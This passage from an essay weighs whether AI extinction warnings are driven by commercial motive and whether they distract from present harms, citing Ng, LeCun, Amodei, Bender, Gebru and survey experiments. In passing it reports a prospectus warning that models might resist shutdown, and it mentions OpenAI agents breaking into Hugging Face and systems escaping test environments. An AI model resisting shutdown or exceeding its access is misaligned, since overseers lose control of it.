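In an interview with the Australian Financial Review at the end of October 2023, Ng said some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He said lobbyists then used this fear to argue for damaging laws. In this dispute "open source" mostly means open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) adds that he favoured "thoughtful regulation" but thought it "massively, colossally dumb" to require licences for AI.

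Ng named nobody, but Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) listed Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, Hinton and Bengio as people who had "pushed this line". Hinton replied on X that Ng was alleging a big-tech conspiracy, and that one fact didn't fit it: "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat."

This reply defends Hinton better than it answers Ng. Ng's argument requires only that several companies have the same incentive, not that they conspired, and he hadn't said that Hinton was working for any of them. But the reply does show that Hinton's warning wasn't part of his job. He gave up a post to speak, though at 75 he was giving up less than a younger researcher would have.

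LeCun agreed with Ng but did not call Hinton insincere. In a post to Hinton, he said that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models. He warned that if those people's attempt at regulatory capture succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI. Hinton's and LeCun's posts can both be true, because someone can leave a company to speak freely and then say something that benefits it.

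### Ng's list of incentives

That December, Ng gave the United States Senate a longer version. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he conceded that some people who promote such fears are sincere, then listed the incentives to exaggerate. He argued that large companies want licences and burdensome reporting duties that would "pull up the ladder" behind them, that non-profits can raise money to fight dangers they have invented, and that individuals gain fame and speaking fees by talking loudly about AI's harms.

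The list of those with a motive to exaggerate covers nearly everyone who could issue a warning. If companies, charities and individuals all have a reason to exaggerate every danger, that motive can't help anyone distinguish real dangers from false ones. People also become famous by ridiculing warnings, as several of the dissenters have.

In the same statement, Ng offered an explanation that doesn't depend on motive. He cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's observation that people asked about a disaster picture it and then overestimate its probability, and he thought that even AI scientists might do this. (His own estimate for one takeover scenario was one in ten million over a century.) Sincerely overestimating the risk in this way would be a better reason to discount Hinton than any of the listed incentives, because it could affect someone with no commercial interest.

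### Whom would the rules shut out?

Regulatory capture usually works through costs that don't grow with the size of the firm. Suppose a licence costs every developer 20 million dollars a year in lawyers, audits and tests. A company with 20 billion dollars of revenue would spend a thousandth of it on the licence, while a start-up with 20 million would have to spend all of it. The large company may therefore welcome the rule despite the expense, because it would drive smaller competitors out of business.

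Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a partisan piece that accuses the AI companies of this, cites the Chicago meatpackers as a precedent. The large packers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets to them. When Congress extended inspection in 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* had disgusted the public, the large packers got the Treasury to keep paying the inspectors, while smaller packers now had to meet federal standards too. This is a good example of capture, but the danger was real whatever the packers stood to gain, since federal investigators confirmed much of the filth Sinclair had described.

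The evidence on whether the AI industry has behaved like the packers is mixed. In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, an early attempt at binding safety rules. Their opposition is evidence against the view that the whole industry wants to be regulated, although a company that hopes to shape the rules may still fight a bill that someone else wrote. By September 2026 OpenAI had changed its approach. According to Malone News, its head of global affairs called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September, endorsed four California bills, and said that the policy window was open and that OpenAI intended to use it.

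Anthropic fits the accusation better than its competitors do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that AI should be more heavily regulated, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the products of Anthropic and OpenAI. Shepard and Eastland, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, report that dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI, then urged Washington in a letter not to restrict open models. The heads of Nvidia and Microsoft signed it, but Anthropic didn't. Amodei denied that his company had ever wanted to ban open-weight models, but he asked for compulsory safety tests on all models, open and closed, before release, and for measures to slow China's progress.

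Such tests would hurt Moonshot and might help Anthropic, whose own models are closed. They would also make sense if Amodei were right about the danger, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model or monitor its use once people have downloaded it. He would have written much the same blog post whether he wanted to protect Anthropic's business or sincerely feared open models, so the policy he proposes is very weak evidence of his motive.

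The details of a proposed law can be more revealing. Two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to the blogger Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, the bill's full licensing scheme applies only to companies with very large revenues and spending on AI. It would therefore spare Ng's start-ups and put the heaviest duties on the companies he suspects of wanting the law. Opponents reply that a regulator could lower the thresholds later, which is true of any threshold. But a rich company that publishes open models would fall under the scheme from the start, so any barrier to competition would mainly obstruct other very large companies.

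### Does fear sell AI?

Most leaders of the richest technology companies have played down the danger from AI, though we'd expect these companies to do most of the talking about extinction if such talk were good for business in general. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta chose "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to almost everyone in the industry, told the New Yorker that year that AI was only processing data. One exception was Microsoft's chief technology officer, who signed the 2023 statement.

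So the accusation can be about the few companies whose main product is a leading AI model, but not about "Big Tech", the term Ng and others often use. The heads of those few companies did warn of extinction, and the companies may gain from fear in ways that a seller of chips or office software doesn't.

In Ng's version of the charge, claiming to have built something that could end humanity impresses investors. LeCun has contradicted him. He told Forlini (2026) in an interview on 1 October 2026, in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that when Altman and Amodei tell people AI can kill us all, it is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Yet in April he had dismissed Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. According to Public Policy's *I dubbi del settore sulle reali capacità del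 nuovo modello di Anthropic*, he blamed self-delusion and regarded the claims as marketing.

LeCun's two remarks are easier to reconcile than they seem. Anthropic said that Mythos was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software, and a bank will pay for that ability, but the chance that some later model causes human extinction gives the bank no reason to pay more. Talk of extinction may still work as an indirect boast about a product's abilities, but companies can boast without it, and most do.

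The investor Steve Eisman, known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, suggested a motive closer to panic. He said on CNBC in September 2026 that the AI companies have realised nothing protects their business from competitors and are "trying to manufacture a crisis that will create regulation". Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’* reports his remark beside those of Huang and Zuckerberg, who both rejected a coordinated slowdown that week. Huang's company sells chips and Zuckerberg's builds models, so both men would lose from a slowdown.

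### The sale of Anthropic's shares

The suspicion grew in the autumn of 2026 because Anthropic was about to go public. Ng told Bloomberg TV on 17 September that he was dismayed by the previous two weeks: "This wave of PR has kicked up again, for probably similar purposes" (NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science*). The computer scientist Wendy Hall told the BBC in October that some of the alarm could be marketing ahead of the companies' stock market debuts.

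The wave began with Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, wrote that Ng saw the wave as a campaign, but that her publication's own reporting had found imitation rather than coordination. Coxon had some help with publicity. Malone News notes that the Wall Street Journal published its story 18 minutes before he posted, and Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, an opinion piece hostile to Anthropic, says that a communications firm was seeking interviews for him. But this doesn't show that he was campaigning for Anthropic. His post attacked the company, and after the share sale he told reporters that only political action would slow such companies down. Anthropic is very unlikely to have commissioned those statements if it wanted a high share price.

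According to the Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, which relays a Reuters report, Anthropic also warned investors in its draft prospectus that its models might resist being switched off, and that advanced AI could be catastrophic for humanity or even threaten its existence. This is weak evidence of sincerity, because investors can sue a company that leaves a known risk out of its prospectus, so lawyers include every risk they can think of. But the warnings are also a poor advertisement, since the opinion piece took them seriously and concluded that Congress should postpone the sale.

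The sale went ahead in November at a valuation of 1.5 trillion dollars, and the first day of trading ended at 1.3 trillion (The Standard, *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*, 2026). The warnings clearly hadn't ruined the company, but nobody can tell from the price alone whether they had raised it, lowered it or made no difference.

A company can also benefit commercially from fears about AI that it sincerely holds. Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* argues that Anthropic's support for regulation helps it recruit and keep the best researchers, many of whom are worried themselves, and that the message works because it is sincere.

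### Fears that came before the companies

The blogger Alexander (2026) replied to the critics in mid-October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He argued that researchers outside the companies worry as much as those inside, that the companies' heads were worried before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be very stupid. He concluded that all the stories about corporate motives were "clearly false".

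For researchers outside the industry, he cites a large survey of mostly academic authors, and then Hinton and Bengio. He writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, which is true of Hinton only after he left Google. The former insiders he cites are stronger examples. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though refusing could have cost him two million dollars in shares. Coxon left Anthropic before his shares had fully vested.

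Coxon's case is less clear-cut than Kokotajlo's because Coxon kept his OpenAI shares. According to The Standard, he called them "blood money" in November, said that he liked money, and after some public ridicule promised to give their whole value to AI safety organisations. But even before that promise, he was calling for a slowdown that would presumably have lowered their value.

Alexander's best evidence about company heads concerns Amodei. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in the technology industry, Amodei took part in a long debate about the danger of superintelligence. A 62-page record of it survives. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he worried about an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped they could be made to cooperate. He was asking for much the same cooperation in September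 2026.

This is close to conclusive evidence against the claim that Amodei made up his fear to sell Anthropic's products, though it doesn't rule out that he later used the fear commercially. A man who has been afraid of fire since childhood may found a smoke alarm company, then lobby for a law that requires the alarm he has patented. His fear is sincere and fires are dangerous, but legislators should still examine how the law would benefit him. Amodei's record from 2013 supports the sincerity of his general worry. It doesn't show whether he has chosen the best rules for open-weight models, or why he is louder in some months than in others.

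His 2013 statements are the least open to suspicion, but they are also the least informed, because he hadn't yet worked on the systems he now knows from the inside. A reader who wants to know what he learned from that work has to rely on statements he has made since, when he had a commercial interest.

Self-interest can shape a sincere belief too. While still at Meta, LeCun described how this might work. He wrote on Threads that Amodei was "a doomer" who kept building the thing he feared, so he was either dishonest or had a superiority complex that made him think only he was enlightened enough to have such powerful AI (The Decoder). It is convenient for the head of an AI company to believe that the danger is real but that their own company must stay in front. Only the belief about the company is convenient, though, because the danger on its own would be a reason to stop.

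Some of the harshest critics of Anthropic's motives thought the company was exploiting a danger that they themselves feared. Before the share sale, more than 80 researchers, executives and academics signed a statement that called the company reckless and accused it of lobbying for regulation that would favour it. UA.News' *More than 80 experts warn investors ahead of Anthropic’s IPO* lists the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl among the signatories, along with Max Tegmark, who had argued beside Bengio in Toronto.

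### What the dissenters stood to gain

Capacity reports that LeCun told Axios in April 2026, "Don't listen to CEOs," arguing that they have a vested interest in exaggerating the power of what they sell. A vested interest can also lead people to play down a danger, and LeCun has had one for most of his time in this dispute.

LeCun worked for Meta for twelve years, seven of them as chief AI scientist (De Agostini, 2026, *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*). In 2023 Meta was the best-known American publisher of open-weight language models, so the licences and restrictions he attacked would have fallen on his employer. Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* describes an earlier case. In 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting to ask him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook might harm the world. He brought several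 of his researchers, including LeCun, for support.

LeCun then founded AMI Labs, which builds world models and raised a billion dollars in March 2026. He expects world models to displace language models. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun warns AI labs like OpenAI and Anthropic* points out that his prediction of a "big bubble explosion" at those companies isn't entirely selfless, since investors who lost faith in language models might move their money to his company, although a crash could also hurt the whole market.

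LeCun denied the danger of extinction at Meta in 2023 and again at AMI Labs in 2026. He accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in November 2025, when he was reportedly preparing to leave Meta (The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*), and according to De Agostini he still worries more about capture than about extinction. His consistency on extinction is only weak evidence that his employer didn't influence him, because his interest hardly changed when he moved. Any company that builds AI gains from a calm public and light regulation.

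LeCun's financial interest in criticizing language models has changed a great deal. While he worked at Meta, he called them a passing fad even though the company was spending heavily on them. The same opinion now helps him raise money. His 2023 statements are therefore better evidence of his independent judgement on language models than his current ones, even though the two are nearly identical.

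Ng's interests are more spread out. He founded DeepLearning.AI, which teaches AI, and cofounded Coursera, which sells online courses. He told the Senate that one harm of extinction talk is that it discourages students from entering AI, and those students are his customers. He also set up AI Fund, which builds start-ups. This gives him an indirect stake in open-weight models, because start-ups that make AI applications save money when they can download a good model for free.

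In other respects his testimony conflicts with his interests. He told the Senate to regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology, although Landing AI, the company he ran at the time, sold an application. He did want lighter duties for firms with few users. Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, appointed him to its board in April 2024, but by 2026 he had not softened his criticism of companies that warn of extinction. We might have expected him to do so if he had been acting on his interests.

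| Speaker | Change of interest | View of extinction before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Gave up his job at Google in May 2023 | Already worried when he left |
| LeCun | Left Meta to found AMI Labs | Denied the danger throughout |
| Ng | Joined the board of Amazon in 2024 | Denied any visible route throughout |
| Amodei | From no job in technology in 2013 to the head of Anthropic | Worried throughout |
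| Altman | From cofounder of a non-profit in 2015 to the head of a trillion-dollar company | Warned in 2015 and May 2023; expected no extinction in November 2023; called for slower development in September 2026 |

Only Altman's public position changed much. In 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023, with OpenAI growing fast, he said he didn't think we would all go extinct, and he left extinction out of a September 2024 essay. Commercial success seems to have made him quieter, the opposite of what we would expect if Ng's accusation were right. His return to warnings in 2026 fits the accusation better, but it also came after his own company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

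Melanie Mitchell at the Santa Fe Institute and Emily Bender at the University of Washington had no AI company to protect, so nobody can dismiss their rejection of the warnings as industry influence. Bender has a book to sell, but that is a small financial interest compared with a billion-dollar company.

### How much to take off for a motive

The likelihood ratio shows what a motive does to a warning. Suppose an honest expert would warn of extinction with probability *a* if the danger is real and *b* if it isn't. Now let *m* be the probability that a speaker warns for business reasons, whatever he thinks. His warning then has a likelihood ratio of

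$$\frac{m + (1-m)a}{m + (1-m)b}$$

With invented values of 0.6 for *a* and 0.2 for *b*, an honest warning has a ratio of 3. If *m* is 0.5, the ratio falls to about 1.3. If *m* is 0.9, it falls to 1.04, which is practically no evidence, though it never falls below 1.

If a speaker with a motive to keep quiet suppresses his warning half the time, whether or not the danger is real, both probabilities are halved and the ratio stays at 3. His warnings become rarer but no less informative. In practice people have other motives, such as fame or loyalty to friends, so a warning against the speaker's financial interest still loses some of its value as evidence, though less than other testimony does.

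The same calculation applies to denials. If the honest expert denies the danger whenever he doesn't warn of it, his denial has a ratio of 0.4 to 0.8, or 0.5, which halves the odds of extinction. If he would deny it half the time regardless, because of his employer, the ratio rises to about 0.78. LeCun's statements as a Meta executive deserve this kind of discount. The right value of *m* is unknown, but his record of contradicting Meta about language models suggests that it is fairly small.

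A reader can ask what each speaker stood to gain from a statement when they made it, and give the statement less weight the more they stood to gain, but never treat it as evidence for the opposite view. Amodei's warnings as head of Anthropic and Huang's dismissals as head of Nvidia will then count for little. Kokotajlo's warning, which put two million dollars at risk, should keep most of its weight, and so should Melanie Mitchell's denial.

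## Judging the charge of distraction from present harms

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their colleagues in AI ethics think the public should be concerned about AI because it already does serious harm. They also think talk of extinction draws attention away from this harm and from the companies that cause it.

### The 2021 paper

Their list of harms goes back to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which asked whether the benefits of ever larger language models justified the harms. One concern was energy use. The paper cited an estimate that training one translation model, including an automated search for its best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, when an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. It added that the people most exposed to climate change rarely benefit from such models. For example, residents of the Maldives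 may lose their islands to the sea, but nobody was building a large model for their language, Dhivehi.

They also objected to the training text. OpenAI trained GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67 percent of Reddit's American users were men. The developers of another collection tried to clean it by discarding every page that contained any of about 400 mostly sexual words, which would also have removed pages by and for gay and transgender people. A model trained on such text reproduces its prejudices, and nobody can properly check a collection too large to document.

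Bender and colleagues compared language models to parrots mostly to warn about how people read the models' output. We are so used to finding a speaker's intention behind fluent language that we find one where there is none, and then trust what we read. In their most concrete example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew.

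None of these harms requires an intelligent machine, and some happen because people wrongly think the machine understands. The proposed remedies were modest. Developers should document their data, imagine how a project might fail, and consider marking machine-written text so that people can detect it. Common Dreams' *Women Fighting Authoritarianism and Corporate Power Honored With Right Livelihood Award* (2026) reports that Google fired Gebru after she wrote the paper, so she wasn't serving her employer's interests.

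### The protest against the pause letter

The pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* in its warning about "human-competitive intelligence". Bender and colleagues had argued nearly the opposite about intelligence, and had treated the belief that language models possess it as one of the dangers. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Margaret Mitchell's reaction: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

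The formal reply came on 31 March 2023 from DAIR (2023), the Distributed AI Research Institute that Gebru founded. It agreed with the letter that "unelected tech leaders" shouldn't make the important decisions, and it accepted the idea of watermarks for synthetic text, which the 2021 paper had already raised. It rejected the talk of "powerful digital minds" as hype and fearmongering, and complained that the letter addressed none of the harm already under way, including the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

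That complaint goes too far, since the letter asked for watermarks, which are a remedy for synthetic media, and for liability when AI causes harm. The disagreement about responsibility is deeper. The statement says that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," which is close to Ng's later warning about businesses that blame a rogue AI. DAIR wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and answer for their products' output. It also wanted the people affected, such as gig workers, artists and migrants facing automated border controls, to have a say.

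Bender and Alex Hanna took the argument to a wider public in Scientific American later in 2023, under a headline about focusing on real harm instead of "end-of-humanity hype". Their examples included wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography. In *The AI Con*, they argue that people who fear superintelligence and people who promise it make the same mistake of assuming that the technology is enormously powerful and bound to arrive.

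### Gebru and Bender in 2026

Neither Bender nor Gebru has softened her position. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026), an episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna criticised a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted on the existential threat of AI, and described his "descent into doomerism". Gebru received the Right Livelihood Award on 30 September. The foundation honoured her for challenging the power of a few companies and exposing harm that AI systems already do, according to the Associated Press article *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026).

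In a CNN interview that autumn, summarised in Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, Gebru objected that discussion keeps moving to hypothetical autonomous machines and rivalry with China, which leaves discrimination and opaque decisions in the background. According to MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*, another second-hand account, she thinks OpenAI uses mathematical results to impress laypeople with a superintelligence that doesn't exist, and she complains that the time between such an announcement and a bill from Sanders keeps getting shorter. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that he announced his bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, the day OpenAI released its model Astra.

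The harms on their list haven't gone away either. The Indian Express' *Ethics precedes regulation* reports Margaret Mitchell's remark in Cairo that healthcare AI systems fail more often for women, and in the United States for Black women in particular.

### Attention and probability

Sara Hooker, who used to work with Google and cofounded Adaption, briefly made the sceptical case in September 2026. NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* reports that she worries about misinformation and who gets access to AI, and quotes her asking why people are "so centered on this one future event". She also said that extinction "isn't a credible risk". Her claim about where attention should go could be true even if her claim about what will happen were false.

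Talk of extinction can take attention away from present harms whether or not the danger is real. Suppose it pulled half of a regulator's staff away from discrimination cases. That would be no less likely if the danger were real, and probably a little more likely, because real dangers tend to attract attention. The diversion is therefore almost no evidence either way about extinction, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.

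Calling the warnings a "distraction" also assumes part of what the critics need to show. The warnings are a distraction only if the danger isn't serious, or if paying attention to it does no good. A reader who already thinks extinction very unlikely can reasonably conclude that the warnings waste time, but she can't then treat that conclusion as further evidence that extinction is unlikely.

### Three experiments on distraction

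Whether crowding-out happens is a factual question, but for a long time people on both sides just asserted an answer. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested it with three online experiments in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They balanced the samples by gender and political leaning.

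Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ more in content than in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the May and June experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened.

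As intended, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
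| Capability, 1 to 5 | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

(The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment allows for the many comparisons in the study, for which Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance.)

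Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the first is clearly more than chance. The only decrease, in perceived impact in May, is what the critics would predict, and it narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. It didn't recur in June, when the sample was larger. Based on June's unadjusted p-value of 0.45, the true effect that month was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. A small distraction effect is therefore still possible, but a large one looks unlikely, at least in this setting.

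The paper's title is bolder than this, and some readers went further still. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a statement from her employer, the University of Zurich, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

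The experiments also leave out much of what the critics fear. People can raise one rating without lowering another, but a Senate committee has limited time, and an afternoon spent on superintelligence leaves less for software that denies people benefits. (Hoes and Gilardi also had people rank the risks in the first two experiments, which does force a choice, but they base their conclusion on the ratings.) Participants answered right after reading, and even the control group had already lived through a year of extinction headlines.

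One result fits the critics' case. Bender and her co-authors had argued that such talk inflates people's belief in what machines can do, and the headlines did raise people's ratings of AI's capability. But that is deception only if the higher ratings are wrong, which brings us back to the question of probability.

### Laws and research money

Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight biased software, argued in October 2023 that a focus on hypothetical dangers shifts money and legislative attention away from present harms. Her version of the charge is better than one about public opinion, but it is also harder to test.

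The early evidence from governments is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four round tables on risk concerned subjects related to extinction, and only one concerned democracy, civil rights and fairness. The government said that existing national and international bodies could handle the other risks better. That was a sensible reason for the agenda, but it may have frustrated people who had waited years for those bodies to act.

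In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave DAIR 1 million dollars for three years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave 1.1 million for two years, raising the yearly amount from about 333,000 dollars to 550,000. Ford's support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from about 114,000 dollars a year to about 443,000 over the same period. On 1 November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than 200 million dollars for work on AI's present effects. These figures rule out a collapse in funding, but funding might have grown faster without the warnings, since ChatGPT had made every kind of work on AI more fashionable at the same time.

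By late 2026 the extinction warnings had supporters in Congress. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wanted Congress's top priority to be reining in the leading laboratories, pausing advanced development and banning superintelligence. If most of her colleagues acted on that priority, other AI bills would probably have to wait.

But attention to present harms can also crowd out concern about extinction. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* cites the analyst Anton Leicht, who says that environmental groups and labour unions have larger lobbies than people worried about catastrophe, so they will win when the two conflict. Sanders spoke at length about extinction when he announced an AI bill in 2026, but Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, his likely successor as leader of the populist left, used the word "existential" for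 deepfakes, electricity prices and immigration enforcement.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) also doubt that extinction holds the public's attention for long. They argue that messages about it haven't mobilised people for long, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group that wants more public engagement with AI, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages work. If they are right, talk of extinction draws less attention away from present harms than the critics fear.

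### Can a society manage both?

Dan Hendrycks, who organised the May statement, replied to the charge as soon as it appeared, writing that societies can manage several risks at once and that it would be reckless either to attend only to present harms or to ignore them. A Nature editorial told people to stop talking about doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly response to that editorial, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. On that view, calling extinction "hypothetical" isn't enough reason to ignore it.

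Richards and colleagues replied to Hendrycks that institutions have limited attention as well as limited money, and that people take cues from each other about what to attend to. Societies can manage pandemics and road accidents at the same time, but they do it through separate agencies and budgets that people had to fight for. In 2023 the United States had no agency for either the present harms of AI or the risk of extinction.

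Janet Haven, who directs the research institute Data & Society, offered a way to reduce the conflict. In *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023), prepared for the Senate's December forum on doomsday scenarios, she argued that laws against present harms would also build the defences needed later. If developers must test their systems and report the results, regulators will notice new dangers sooner. If they must disclose their training data, someone can find and remove instructions for chemical weapons. A legal right not to use a system that fails its tests would help patients now and might help everyone later.

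This is persuasive, but the overlap is only partial. A law that covers only the most powerful models would miss a crude program that wrongly cuts off somebody's welfare payments, and auditing welfare software wouldn't help anyone contain a system that can break out of its test environment. Somebody still has to divide the money, and the division ought to depend on how likely each harm is and how much a given sum would reduce it. So people who disagree about priorities will eventually have to argue about probability too.

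### The critics' arguments about probability

Some of these researchers' claims do bear on whether extinction will happen. The most direct is Bender's claim that language models don't understand anything. If this lack of understanding also limits what they can do, a takeover by their successors is much less likely.

Haven's objection was about evidence. She accepted that doomsday is a possible risk but called hypothetical threats "by definition, unprovable and unfalsifiable", and said that no empirical evidence justified making them the main concern of policy. The steps towards such a disaster are easier to test, though, and she herself gives the example of researchers who checked whether generative AI could help create new poisons. She assigned another scenario, a machine that finds and attacks weaknesses in critical infrastructure, to "the realm of thought experiments". Since July 2026,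 people can argue about that scenario using evidence from what happened at Hugging Face, although Hugging Face isn't a power grid.

If the danger comes from systems that nobody will build until the 2030s, the lack of evidence in 2023 should have counted only slightly against it. The chance of seeing no sign of a real danger that early might have been 90 percent, compared with 100 percent if there is no danger. That likelihood ratio of 0.9 would lower an estimate of 10 percent to about 9.1 percent. A lack of evidence becomes more informative as systems approach the level at which the people who issued the warnings expect trouble.

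Haven also contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, whose effects were known when politicians acted to stop their spread. But the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in 1939, six years before anyone exploded one. This precedent only partly supports the AI warners, because physicists had already split uranium and could calculate how much energy it released, while nobody has a similar calculation for superintelligence.

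Other arguments from the same critics would raise a reader's estimate of the risk of extinction. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that engineers can't properly test an artificial general intelligence for safety, because a system meant to do everything has no defined task to test it on. They doubt that anyone should try to build one, and they wanted researchers to build systems for specific purposes instead. They don't predict that a general system will kill us, but their argument implies that if a company did build one, nobody would know whether it was safe.

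The critics' low opinion of AI companies has a similar effect. DAIR described the race towards larger models as a series of choices "driven by the profit motive", which regulation can change. This view offers hope if governments regulate, but it contradicts LeCun's assurance that makers will decline to build an unsafe machine. Like the first imaginary dissenter in the earlier calculation, Bender and Gebru are confident almost entirely because of their view of what the technology can do. A reader who doubts that view should not expect the rest of their argument to reassure her.

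### Longtermism and where the fear came from

In its March 2023 statement, DAIR blamed the pause letter on longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is among our most important moral priorities. It called longtermism a "dangerous ideology" and associated the Future of Life Institute with a vision of enhanced posthumans who colonise space and create trillions of digital people.

Gebru and Torres developed this into a history, arguing that the pursuit of general AI grew out of seven overlapping movements that they call TESCREAL, from the movements' initials: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace these movements to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics and think that its contempt for supposedly inferior people survives in them. They also argue that talk of safety and benefit to humanity helps AI builders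 avoid accountability.

Much of this history could be accurate without making extinction any less likely, because the origin of an idea doesn't determine whether it is true. August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail, but chemists accept the ring because of later evidence. Likewise, the critics' own political commitments don't refute what they say about biased software.

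Longtermism does affect how much a given probability matters. Suppose 8 billion people are alive, and a longtermist also counts ten trillion who might live later. The table shows each number multiplied by the probability of extinction.

| Probability of extinction | Expected deaths among living people | Expected loss of future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 800 million | 1 trillion |
| 0.1 percent | 8 million | 10 billion |
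| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 1 million |

Nobody needs longtermism to be alarmed by a 10 percent or even a 0.1 percent chance of extinction, because the expected deaths among people now alive are enormous. At one in ten million, Ng's figure for one takeover scenario, the expected deaths fall to 800, and the risk would compete for priority with many ordinary dangers, possibly including the harm AI already does. Extinction would then be an overriding priority only if we counted the trillions of future people, and Gebru and Torres would be right that the case rested on a contestable ideology. Their critique is therefore strongest for readers who already think the probability is tiny.

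The history may also explain why so many people hold the same opinion, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. But it doesn't explain the converts' views well. Hinton and Bengio came from outside these movements, and DAIR itself was "dismayed" at how many computing professionals had signed the pause letter. The converts may still have taken the argument from people inside the movements, but then they had to judge it for themselves, with knowledge of neural networks that most longtermist philosophers lack.

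## Comparing the forecasting records of both sides

The last of Goldman's five sources of evidence is track records. Both sides have made nearer-term forecasts about AI, and several can now be checked.

### How to score a forecast

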